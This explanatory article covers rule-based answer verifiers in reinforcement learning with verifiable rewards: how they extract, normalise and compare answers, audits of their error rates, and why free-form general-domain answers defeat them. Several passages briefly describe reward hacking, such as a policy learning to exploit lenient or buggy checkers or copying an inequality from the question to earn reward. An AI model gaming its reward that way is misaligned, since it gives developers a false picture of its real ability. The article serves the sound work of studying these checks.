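# Why rule-based answer verifiers fail on general-domain reasoning, and what that costs in reinforcement learning

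## Training reasoning models with an automatic answer check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models with a computer program that checks each answer and sets the reward. The model attempts a question whose answer the developers already have, the program compares the model's answer with the known one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before giving a final answer. The check works well when answers are numbers or formulas, but much less well on questions from physics, chemistry, finance, law or history, where one correct answer can take many forms and a simple program recognises only some of them.

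RLVR is a form of post-training, the further training that follows a model's long initial training on ordinary text. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, divides post-training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked examples. Preference tuning trains it towards responses that people like, often using a second model that has learned to predict their preferences. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLVR replaces the second model with a program, such as a set of tests for computer code or a matching rule for short answers.

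*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024. The method kept the training objective of RLHF but replaced the learned reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Lambert and colleagues acknowledged that others had already done this for mathematics alone. Their training set contained roughly 30,000 prompts, covering school arithmetic, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. The checks were simple. For the arithmetic problems, the program compared the last number in the response with the stored answer. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, improved modestly, from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on the arithmetic test GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 percent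 on the harder MATH test.

Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported very different results. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had never been trained to imitate worked solutions, and rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for following a set format. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The approach spread quickly, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a study of how such training carries over between kinds of task, describes reinforcement learning against rules or other verifiers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning.

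### One turn of the loop

Each training step starts with a batch of questions, each paired with a reference answer that the developers stored in advance and assume is correct. The model being trained, called the policy, answers each question several times, with some randomness in its word choice so that the attempts, called rollouts, differ. A verifier then checks whether each rollout's final answer matches the reference answer, and assigns a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Finally, an optimisation algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make rollouts like the rewarded ones more probable.

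To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model in the AIME result above, DeepSeek-AI drew 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps. That run required more than five million verdicts, which is too many for human graders and enough that a slow checking program would delay training.

That run used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with a learned reward model instead of a verifier. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of current training with verifiable rewards. A correct answer is much more informative on a question the policy nearly always gets wrong than on one it nearly always gets right, so each reward has to be judged against the reward expected for that question. PPO, an older algorithm that Lambert and colleagues used, trains another model to predict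 the expected reward, and that model is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO removes the need for this model by comparing each rollout with the other rollouts for the same question.

The comparison produces a number called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts for the question, $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th rollout, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The mean is the average reward in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average.

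If the verifier accepts the answers from four rollouts in a group of eight, the rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. An accepted rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a rejected one has (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

An even split is the symmetrical case. In general, if the verifier accepts $k$ of the $G$ rollouts, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, as Bay and Yearick write it. Some algebra then gives each accepted rollout an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each rejected one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. With one acceptance in eight, the accepted rollout gets about +2.65 and each of the other seven about −0.38. A lone success on a hard question thus pulls much harder than any one success on an easier question. If the verifier accepts all eight, or none, every reward equals the mean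 and every advantage is zero. The group then teaches the policy nothing in that step. (The formula as printed would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.)

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The update raises the probability of each token at its position if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. To keep the steps small, GRPO limits the credit it gives for changing a token's probability within one update and penalizes the policy for drifting far from an earlier copy of itself. Neither safeguard depends on whether the answer is correct, so the verifier's 1s and 0s are the only information about correctness in the calculation.

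### The case for rules

For mathematics and logic, DeepSeek-AI used a rule-based verifier, a hand-written program that extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes its notation and compares it with the reference answer. The obvious alternative in early 2025 was a neural reward model, a second network trained to score responses. *DeepSeek-R1* rejects this option for reasoning tasks mainly because the researchers had observed that neural reward models were susceptible to reward hacking, in which a policy in a long training run tends to find responses that score highly without being good. Developers can respond by retraining the reward model, but that takes substantial computing power and further complicates an already complicated system.

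In the last stage of training the finished model, they used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness because no rule could measure those qualities. They limited the preference-based rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps, having found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. In 2024, Lambert and colleagues had found a milder problem when they added a reward model's scores to the verifier's rewards. Their test results became noisier, and they advised against combining the two.

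Rule-based verifiers also save human labour. Supervised fine-tuning needs full worked solutions, and preference tuning needs people to compare responses. A rule-based verifier needs only a question and a short reference answer, and exam archives and competition sites have many of these. Because the verifier checks only the final answer, the policy can reach it with any method of reasoning. DeepSeek-AI especially valued this freedom because its researchers suspected that human-written solutions would limit the model to human habits of reasoning.

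In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give much the same account of why RLVR appealed to developers: the reward takes little compute, requires no human annotation, and has a reputation for being hard to game. They consider this reputation partly undeserved, since some automatic checkers accept wrong answers that a policy can learn to produce. The reputation is fairly well deserved for a rule that compares a short final answer with a stored one, because a policy has few ways to match "4.9 J" other than writing 4.9 J.

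The rules did restrict which questions could be used. DeepSeek-AI's training set included 26,000 mathematics problems with a number, an expression or an equation as the answer. It left out proofs, whose correctness is difficult to determine. It also had 22,000 questions in physics, chemistry, biology and other sciences, all multiple choice with four to eight options, so the verifier only had to match the chosen option. The policy was therefore trained on science questions without ever having to write an answer in its own words for a rule to check.

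Some tasks, such as writing a poem, have no reference answer to check against. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, therefore treats RLVR as a complement to human feedback. But many questions outside mathematics, and some within it, have a definite correct answer that can be written in several ways. For *General-Reasoner* (2025), Ma, Liu and colleagues gathered about 230,000 questions with short, checkable answers from educational websites, across mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance, the social sciences and the humanities. Researchers call training on such questions general-domain reasoning. Many of the answers are free-form, in the model's own words or notation, so the verifier must determine whether two different pieces of text give the same answer.

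### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier can reject a correct answer, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. "Correct" refers only to the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as correct, and most RLVR systems reward it.

Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, of which 50 are correct, and a verifier sorts them as follows. The figures are invented for illustration.

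| | Verifier accepts (reward 1) | Verifier rejects (reward 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Answer is wrong | 2 (false positives) | 48 | 50 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 20 percent. Gupta and Joshi define this rate as the probability that a correct answer receives a reward of 0. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 40 of 42, or about 95 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, here 2 of 50, or 4 percent.

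The two headline measures can come apart completely. A verifier that accepted nothing except an exact copy of the reference answer would have nearly perfect precision, and its recall could still be dreadful. Precision also depends on how good the policy is. Suppose the policy were right only 10 times in 100 and the verifier's two error rates stayed at 20 and 4 percent. It would accept 8 correct answers and, on average, 3.6 wrong ones, and precision would fall to about 69 percent. Recall would stay at 80 percent, because it concerns only the correct answers. (A real verifier's recall may well shift too, if a better policy starts to phrase its answers differently.)

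A developer watching this run would see a success rate of 42 percent when the true rate was 50 percent. The training log would not show the gap because it records a 0 both for wrong answers and for correct answers that the verifier failed to match. To find the false negatives, a person or a stronger model has to reread the rejected answers.

Ma and colleagues give an example from their own data. The question asks for the work done in pushing a 1 kg box horizontally for one metre across a surface with a coefficient of friction of 0.5. The frictional force is 0.5 × 1 × 9.8 = 4.9 newtons, and work is force times distance, so the reference answer is "4.9 J". The model answered "4.9 N·m", which is equivalent because a joule is by definition one newton-metre. A language model acting as verifier accepted the answer, but the rule-based verifier rejected it. In training with the rule-based verifier,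 that rollout earns a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer such as "49 J".

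## How a rule-based verifier decides, and why mathematics suits it

A rule-based verifier takes the policy's response and the reference answer as input, and in most implementations it doesn't receive the question. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a program for checking mathematical answers, extracts the answers, standardises them, and then compares them. Other rule-based verifiers work in much the same way, differing mainly in how much mathematical notation they can interpret.

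A simple case shows where a rule-based verifier goes wrong. Suppose the question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, the reference answer is 1/2, and the policy answers 0.5.

### Finding the final answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it reaches an answer, so developers instruct it to mark the answer in a fixed way. The usual way is to put the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to type formulas. Formulas can also contain braces (one half is `\frac{1}{2}`), so a program that stopped at the first closing brace would cut the answer short. The sample code in NVIDIA's *equivalence match* finds the last box in the response, counts opening and closing braces, and stops when they balance. If there is no box, the reward is 0, even if the response states the answer clearly elsewhere.

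Developers also use other markers. In the manual for verl, a widely used reinforcement learning library, *Implement Reward Function for Dataset* gives a school arithmetic example in which the policy must write its answer after four hash signs. An exact match earns 1 point, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The arithmetic checker in XTuner, another training library, has a strict mode that requires the hash signs and a flexible mode that takes the last number in the text.

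Flexible extraction can find correct answers that lack the marker, but it can also pick up the wrong text. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a simplified version of the checker for the Qwen2.5-Math models, looks for a box, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", and finally for the last number. A response that ends "so the probability is 1/2", with no box, yields 2. Flexible extraction can also let wrong answers pass. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated 120 wrong responses to simple arithmetic questions, and a checker that accepted the first number it found passed 100 of them. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and parsing numbers more strictly eliminated the rest. But strictness narrowed the range of acceptable formats. When Ray tested existing open-source software, a final-answer checker stricter than Math-Verify could interpret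 76 of 100 responses, while Math-Verify could interpret 90.

In the coin example, the policy puts 0.5 in a box and the verifier extracts it without trouble.

### Normalising the string

Next, the program removes differences that should not matter. ByteDance's *math_utils.py*, a slightly altered copy of verl's checker for the MATH dataset, deletes spaces, line breaks, degree signs and commands that resize brackets. It drops a short prefix such as "x =", adds a zero before a bare decimal point, and turns a/b into the LaTeX fraction `\frac{a}{b}`. Then it compares the two strings character by character.

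The program converts the reference 1/2 to `\frac{1}{2}`. It accepts the answer 0.5 only because one line of code replaces the exact string "0.5" with `\frac{1}{2}`. It has no such line for other decimals and no general rule for turning decimals into fractions, so it rejects 0.25 when the reference is 1/4, and even 0.50 when the reference is 1/2.

Normalisation can also remove too much. ModelScope's code deletes units of measurement using a hand-made list, drawn mainly from a set of word problems. The list includes kilograms and miles, but also monkeys, soldiers, apples and single letters such as "m", "g" and "a". An answer of a + 5 therefore becomes +5 and matches a reference answer of 5.

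### Comparing values

More capable verifiers go on to compare what the strings mean. If both are plain numbers, the program can compare them numerically. Exact equality would be too strict for decimals, since no finite decimal equals 1/3, so programs allow a small relative tolerance. With $a$ for the answer and $r$ for the reference, a typical test is

$$\frac{|a - r|}{|r|} \le 10^{-4}$$

If the reference is 1/3, an answer of 0.33333 passes because it differs by only one part in 100,000, while 0.33 fails because it differs by one part in 100. ModelScope's code uses this tolerance to compare the answer with the reference, a hundredth of the reference and a hundred times the reference, so that 50 (percent) can match 0.5. This also makes it accept 500 when the reference is 5.

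The numerical test alone may not be enough for the coin example, because the routine that reads "0.5" as a number usually fails on "1/2". In the last stage, the verifier uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, to subtract one answer from the other and simplify. If the result is zero, the answers are equal. One half minus 0.5 is zero, and HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the manual for another checker of this type, lists this pair among those the checker accepts.

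Algebra covers far more cases than the special line for 0.5. Given (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, SymPy expands the square, the terms cancel, and the verifier accepts the match without needing a rule for that pair. Rule-based verification works as well as it does in mathematics mainly because one general procedure covers infinitely many ways of writing the same quantity.

### Three implementations

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compares three verifiers common in reinforcement learning research. The verl checker relies on string matching and cannot evaluate a formula. The Qwen-Math checker and Math-Verify both parse LaTeX into mathematical expressions, and Huang and colleagues consider them about equal in practice. The table shows how each design handles four pairs of equivalent answers.

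| Reference and answer | verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number: 0.5 and 0.50 | Rejects | Accepts by value | Accepts by value |
| Fraction: 1/4 and 0.25 | Rejects | Accepts by algebra | Accepts by value or algebra |
| Interval: (1/4, 2) and (0.25, 2) | Rejects | Compares endpoints | Compares endpoints |
| Matrix with an entry 1/4, written as 0.25 | Rejects | Compares entries | Compares size and entries |

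All three accept very few wrong answers on models' real outputs, and string matching misses the most correct ones.

Math-Verify recognizes the widest range of equivalent answers of the three. It can work out that the union of {1, 3} and {2, 4} is {1, 2, 3, 4}, that a < 2 means the same as 2 > a, and that 10% is 0.1. Hugging Face recommends turning off some of this tolerance for training. The program can repair malformed LaTeX when it grades a test, but rewarding malformed LaTeX in training gives the policy no incentive to stop producing it. Developers who follow this advice knowingly reject some mathematically correct answers.

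One of Math-Verify's rules depends on a guess about the question. It accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. The two mean the same thing, but many questions ask the student to solve an inequality, and a policy could earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question. The verifier does not receive the question and cannot check for copying, so the programmers made it treat an interval as the likely sign of a solved problem. A policy that correctly solved some other kind of question would lose its reward if it wrote the result as an inequality and the reference was an interval.

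### When rules are enough

This procedure is reliable when four conditions hold. The answer must be short enough to isolate, and it must have a standard form or at least an equality test that a program can compute. Whether two answers are equal must not depend on the question, and every correct response must match a single reference answer.

A whole number such as 71 suits a rule-based verifier because its digits are its standard form, it fits in an answer box, and a counting problem has only one right count. Decimals suit it less well because the acceptable rounding depends on the question. For 1/3, the answer 0.33 is wrong if the question asks for an exact value but right if it asks for two decimal places.

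Fractions also have a standard form, found by dividing the numerator and denominator by their greatest common divisor, so 12/36 becomes 1/3. However, if the task is to simplify 12/36, a verifier that tests only for equality will wrongly accept 12/36 as an answer because it has the correct value.

To check an interval, the program needs to compare the two endpoints and note whether each is included. This is easy once the notation has been parsed, but (1, 2) can also mean a point in the plane. ModelScope's simplified code strips the outer brackets from (1, 2), treats the comma as a thousands separator and gets 12, so a policy that answered 12 would get the reward.

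Matrices are just as easy to compare. The verifier checks that the two have the same shape and then compares them entry by entry. This test fails when a question has several correct answers and the verifier stores only one. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a non-zero vector, written as a one-column matrix, that becomes a multiple of itself when multiplied by the matrix. If a question asks for an eigenvector and the reference is (1, 2), then (2, 4) and every other non-zero multiple are also correct, but an equality test rejects them. To accept them, the verifier would have to multiply the answer by the matrix in the question and check that the result is a multiple of the answer. That requires a different program, and the verifier would need to store the matrix rather than a reference answer.

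Most school and competition questions avoid these difficulties because examiners, wanting answers that are quick to mark, have long written questions with one short answer. Developers then filter the questions further, as DeepSeek-AI did when it left out proofs. Mathematics therefore suits rule-based verifiers partly by its nature and partly because of how its questions are written and selected.

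### The limit of symbolic algebra

In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that, for some classes of expressions, no program can always determine whether an expression equals zero. According to MathWorld, an online encyclopaedia of mathematics, one such class consists of expressions built from the rational numbers, π, the natural logarithm of 2 and a variable x, using addition, multiplication, composition (putting one function inside another), and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. Any program that tests these expressions will sometimes give a wrong answer or never finish. Since two formulas are equal exactly when their difference is zero, no symbolic verifier can correctly decide whether two answers are equal for every pair of this kind.

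Even when an expression has no variable, deciding whether it equals zero is "a very difficult unsolved problem", according to MathWorld's entry on the constant problem.

In practice the theorem matters little. A verifier can always decide whether two fractions, or two polynomials with rational coefficients, are equal by reducing or expanding both and comparing the results. Nearly all exam answers are of these kinds or close to them. For anything harder, implementers set a time limit, and a comparison that runs out of time normally earns no reward, so undecidable cases add a few false negatives, many fewer than ordinary programming faults cause.

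### An audit of four configurations

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured those faults directly by applying 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, about three fifths of them from standard mathematics datasets and the rest synthetic. Some rewrites preserve the meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop or using a different LaTeX command for the same fraction. If a verifier accepts the original but rejects such a rewrite, the rejection is certainly a false negative, and no person or language model needs to judge the case. Other rewrites change the meaning, for example by adding 1 to a number, so any acceptance is a false positive. Four configurations of widely used software produced 307,420 verdicts in all.

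| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser of the type used for DeepSeekMath | 95.2% |
| Cascade of exact, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, extracting LaTeX | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, extracting plain expressions only | 53.8% |

Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of notation it is meant to handle, so these results are not a ranking. The string normaliser is meant to handle few kinds. Outside that range it rejected all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 rewritten sets, while Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction accepted all the unreduced fractions. The cascade accepted every equivalent answer on which it returned a verdict, and its shortfall came entirely from inputs on which it crashed or otherwise returned none. The spread also depends on the synthetic answers, which Xin added because sets and intervals made up only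 0.1 percent of the answers in the datasets. Without the synthetic answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5 to 88.3 percent.

The two Math-Verify configurations, which differ only in their settings, gave different verdicts on 49.9 percent of the equivalent pairs. A developer who reports only that a run used Math-Verify therefore omits settings that can reverse half the verdicts on inputs like these. Some software makes such differences easy to miss. The parser for MATH rewards in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library uses Math-Verify if it is installed and otherwise uses plain string comparison, with no change to the training script. However, the size of Xin's figure depends partly on the choice of settings. Hugging Face recommends combining LaTeX and plain-expression extraction for models' responses, and describes the combination as the default. Xin calls the configuration with LaTeX extraction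 the default. If that configuration lacked plain-expression extraction, developers who follow Hugging Face's recommendation should see fewer failures.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of the failures in the LaTeX configuration. For example, the configuration accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same string followed by a full stop. Xin concludes that the problem is careless string handling and that earlier work was wrong to blame the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. The data support this only in part. About half of the equivalent pairs (15,704 of 31,266) were whitespace or punctuation rewrites, so their share of the failures partly reflects how many were tested. The configuration rejected 37.2 percent of them, but it also rejected 37.5 percent of the 634 rewritten sets. In real responses a full stop often falls outside the box, where it does no harm, and Xin makes no claim about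 how often each rewrite occurs in practice.

The wrong answers exposed a different fault. Three of the configurations rejected every number that was off by one. The cascade rejected these numbers when the reference was below 10,000 but accepted them all from 10,000 upwards, so it accepted 16.0 percent of the 1,287 cases on which it returned a verdict. It did so because it uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. For a reference of 1,000, an error of 1 is one part in 1,000, which is ten times the tolerance. For a reference of 10,000, the same error is exactly one part in 10,000, so 10,001 passes. At a million, the permitted error is 100. This tolerance suits rounded measurements but not counts, and large counts are common answers in combinatorics, where being off by one is a classic mistake.

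### Faults that better code can fix

A programmer could fix nearly everything in the audit in an afternoon or two, for example by deleting trailing full stops, comparing whole numbers exactly, and catching the crashes. Hugging Face showed how much such repairs can matter when it replaced the checker behind its public ranking of open models. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that the old checker found an answer only if the model wrapped it in one prescribed sentence, could not parse intervals or matrices, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. Regrading all 3,751 models with Math-Verify raised the average score by 4.66 points, or 61 more answers marked correct out of 1,324. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, mainly because those models put their answers in boxes that the old checker could not read.

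Huang and colleagues reproduce two rejected answers that show the limits of this kind of repair. One question asks at how many points the diagonals of an n-sided polygon intersect inside it. The reference is `C_n^4`, the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model answered n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. The two are equal for every n, but the verifier had no rule for reading `C_n^4`. Once a programmer adds one, the verifier can confirm the match with algebra. Similarly, a table of physical units would let it convert the rejected "4.9 N·m" from the friction problem into joules.

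The other question asks for an angle. The reference is π/4, in radians, and the model answered 45°. A programmer could add a rule that multiplies by π/180 wherever a degree sign appears, but that rule wouldn't help if the question said "give β in degrees" and the model correctly answered 45. The verifier would then have to compare "π/4" with "45", which are different numbers and represent the same angle only because of the question's wording. A rule that always accepted this pair would be wrong whenever the question asked for radians, or for something other than an angle.

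Any verifier that receives only the answer and the reference must give the same pair the same verdict, whatever the question. If the pair matches under one question but not under another, as 0.33 and 1/3 do, the verifier will be wrong for one of the questions, however good its parser and algebra. To avoid this, it needs the question as an input and a way to work out from the wording what counts as an answer. In mathematics the wording seldom matters so much, because the form of the reference already fixes most of what the question requires.

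## Why correct answers in ordinary language escape the rules

Outside mathematics, the reference answer alone is a much weaker basis for judging whether another answer is correct. One question in SQuAD, a Stanford dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, asks what types of teachers are retiring the most. The reference answer is "secondary school teachers", but "secondary school" is also correct because the question already supplies the word "teachers". "Secondary school" would make no sense as an answer to "Who is retiring the most?" *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show that whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question.

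### Equivalence for a given question

A grader has to judge whether an answer can stand in for the reference. Bulian and colleagues say it can if it keeps all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessive, given the question and any accompanying passage.

A fuller answer can replace a reference answer that is too brief, but not the reverse. If the reference answer to a question about the weather in Southern California is "infrequent rain", then "rain" is wrong because it drops the part that matters. A symbolic verifier subtracts one answer from the other and checks whether the result is zero. This test gives the same result whichever answer comes first, so it can't accept a fuller answer in place of a shorter one while rejecting the reverse.

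The bigger obstacle is that whether an answer matches the reference can depend on the question, and it is easy to find pairs that match under some questions but not others. A verifier that receives only the answer $a$ and the reference $r$ computes some function $f(a, r)$, so it gives a pair the same verdict under every question. If the pair matches in a share $p$ of the questions where it appears, the verifier's error rate on those questions is at least the smaller of $p$ and $1 - p$, whatever its rules.

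| Reference and answer | They match if the question is | They don't match if it is |
|---|---|---|
| π/4 and 45° | At what angle do the lines cross? | What is the angle in radians? |
| 10 N·m and 10 J | How much work does the motor do? | What torque does the motor exert? |
| 2, 3, 5 and 5, 3, 2 | Which primes divide 30? | What are 3, 5 and 2 in increasing order? |
| secondary school teachers and secondary school | What types of teachers are retiring the most? | Who is retiring the most? |

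Torque, the turning effect of a force, is a force times a distance, like work, so both can be measured in newton-metres. By convention, however, physicists reserve the joule for energy, so a student who gives a torque in joules has named the wrong kind of quantity. With a conversion table that equates the two units, a verifier would accept the correct answer to the friction problem, but it would also accept this mistake.

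Whoever writes the rules must either accept or reject each such pair. Rejecting steadily discards correct answers, but it looks safer because a policy can learn to exploit a rule that accepts wrong ones.

Definitions of a verifier do not always require the question. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as a function that decides whether an answer is equivalent to the reference "given" the question, but makes the question an optional input. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the question to extract the final answer from a long response, but its formal equivalence function takes only that answer and the reference. Its human annotators saw the question and had to judge the match in light of it.

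### Three rejected answers, step by step

Ma and colleagues published three correct answers that their rule-based verifier, built on Math-Verify, rejected and their model-based verifier accepted. They report only the verdicts, so we can only infer the step at which each answer failed from how such programs extract, normalise and compare answers.

One question asks for the line perpendicular to the surface z = x² + y² at the point where x = 4 and y = 1, as a vector equation in a parameter t. The reference is "x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t", and the model answered "4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t". The answer is easy to extract, but the problem probably starts in normalisation, because a rule that removes one "x =" from the front of an answer leaves the other two labels in place. The verifier then compares equations with bare expressions, and subtracting one from the other does not give zero.

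Even if a programmer added a rule that strips all the labels, a term-by-term comparison would still reject correct answers, because the line has infinitely many correct equations. For example, "4 + 16t, 1 + 4t, 17 − 2t" describes the same line, traced twice as fast.

A chemistry question about a solution of ethanol and 1-propanol asks for each substance's partial pressure, its share of the total vapour pressure. The reference answer is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". The model answered in a full sentence, giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and then 26.32 torr for 1-propanol. A rule-based verifier would probably fail to extract this answer correctly. A program that takes the last number gets only 26.32, and one that takes every number gets three, because "1-propanol" contains a 1.

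Even if the program found the two pressures, the answer would fail at the comparison. The second pressure is 0.7 × 37.6 = 26.32, which the reference rounds to 26.3. The two figures differ by about eight parts in 10,000, and a typical tolerance is one part in 10,000, so the program would reject the more precise figure. Loosening the tolerance and checking only that both numbers appear would make the program accept this answer, but it would also accept a wrong answer that swapped the pressures of ethanol and 1-propanol.

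The remaining case is the friction problem, where the reference is "4.9 J" and the answer is "4.9 N·m". The program extracts the answer correctly, so the outcome depends on how it normalises units. If it keeps them, the algebraic comparison treats J, N and m as unrelated symbols and fails, which is presumably what happened. If it deletes them, the answer passes, but so does "4.9 kJ", which is a thousand times too large.

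In all three cases, a programmer can write a fix once the answer is known. But the fixes for the pressures and the units each make the verifier accept a new class of wrong answers, and the fix for the line still rejects most correct answers.

### The kinds of variation

The table below shows several ways a correct answer can differ from the reference. The examples about Tesla, sea level, the Turing machine and immunodeficiency come from Bulian and colleagues, and the one about participants comes from Xu and colleagues. The one about maps is adapted from Chen and colleagues, in whose data the model gave both the option's number and its text. The chemical name is an added illustration.

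| Kind of variation | What the question asks for | Reference | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Whether Tesla graduated | no | He never graduated from the university |
| Surrounding words | A number of participants | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Names and aliases | The acid in vinegar | acetic acid | ethanoic acid |
| Units and rounding | The rise in sea level by 2100 | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m |
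| Level of detail | What a Turing machine emulates | a computer | a very robust and flexible simplification of a computer |
| Lists and partial answers | An acquired cause of immunodeficiency | HIV/AIDS | HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication |
| Option text for option letter | The type of map that shows where coal is found | III | thematic map |

These cases differ in what a verifier needs to handle them. The map question requires the list of options in the question, because nothing in the strings "III" and "thematic map" connects them. The acid requires some chemistry that the question doesn't supply. Units require a conversion table and also the question, which may specify the unit. Huang and colleagues give "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as another pair that rules fail to match.

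Level of detail is harder, because the verifier has to judge which words matter. The extra words about the Turing machine are harmless, but in the same dataset Bulian and colleagues' raters found that "June" could not replace "every June", because "every" changes the meaning. A rule that ignored extra or missing words would wrongly accept "June". Lists raise a similar difficulty. The raters accepted the immunodeficiency answer because what it added to the reference was true and useful, but a program comparing strings would have little to distinguish that addition from a false one.

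Even human graders need a convention for some of these cases. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to accept an option's letter, its text or both, and to go by the text if the two disagreed. They required sentence-length answers only to have the same meaning as the reference. But they required a strict string match for names, places and dates, so an annotator who followed the instructions would reject a well-known alias. The number of false negatives found in a study therefore depends partly on how lenient its graders are.

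A mathematical checker can fail completely on short answers in words. When Chen and colleagues ran Math-Verify on classification questions, where the answer is a label such as "positive" or "negative", it accepted none of the correct answers. Hugging Face built the program for mathematics, so the result shows its narrow scope rather than a defect. "Positive" has no numerical value or algebraic form, which leaves the program with nothing to compute.

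### A taxonomy from mathematics

Ordinary language can also lead rule-based verifiers to reject correct answers in mathematics. Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer problems from Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics questions, four times each. They kept the boxed answers that the rule-based Prime Verifier rejected but two language models both judged correct. They built a taxonomy of seven classes and 31 subclasses from these false negatives, then used a language model to classify the affected questions.

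| Class | Subclasses | Reference | Equivalent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and context | 4 | 16, 3, 1, 1 | w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1 |
| Formatting and syntax | 6 | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Mathematical notation | 5 | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 4 | $2^{-2/3}$ | $1/\sqrt[3]{4}$ |
| Numerical form | 4 | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | 4 | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Choice of symbols | 4 | α, β | a, b |

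Language differences were the most common cause, followed by formatting and then notation. A language model assigned these labels, so the order of close categories is somewhat uncertain. Strikingly, language differences ranked first even though most answers in the dataset are numbers or formulas.

This result differs from that of Xin's audit, in which whitespace and punctuation caused nearly all the failures of one Math-Verify configuration, because the two studies measured different things. Xin rewrote reference answers mechanically and treated the handling of units, boxes and surrounding text as a policy choice for each verifier, so rejections on those grounds never counted as faults. Xu and colleagues used answers that a model had written. Xin's method therefore excluded much of what Xu and colleagues found to be the leading cause, and Xin describes the audit's figures as a lower bound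 on the false negatives that real outputs would produce.

The taxonomy fits general-domain questions only loosely. It groups differences in wording, synonyms and level of detail into a single subclass, phrasing and conciseness. In a set of history or law questions, those differences would probably cause much of the trouble and need many subclasses. The taxonomy has no subclass for option text, since it describes mathematical answers, and none for alternative names of people, places or substances.

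Several of its examples also match only in some contexts. An answer of 1.3% can replace 1.27% if the question allows rounding to one decimal place, but not if it asks for two. "3,14" is the same number as "3.14" in countries that use a decimal comma, but elsewhere it may be a list of two numbers. Xu and colleagues present $x^1, x^2$ as a variant of $x_1, x_2$, which is wrong if the superscripts are powers rather than labels. Turning all 31 subclasses into acceptance rules would therefore create false positives.

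### What earlier work on question answering had found

Researchers knew that string comparison undercounts correct answers long before they used it to set rewards. In 2000, in early work on evaluating question-answering systems at scale, Voorhees and Tice suggested string patterns as a substitute for human graders. Voorhees and Tice also warned, as Bulian and colleagues recount, that a program has great difficulty deciding whether a difference between two strings affects correctness.

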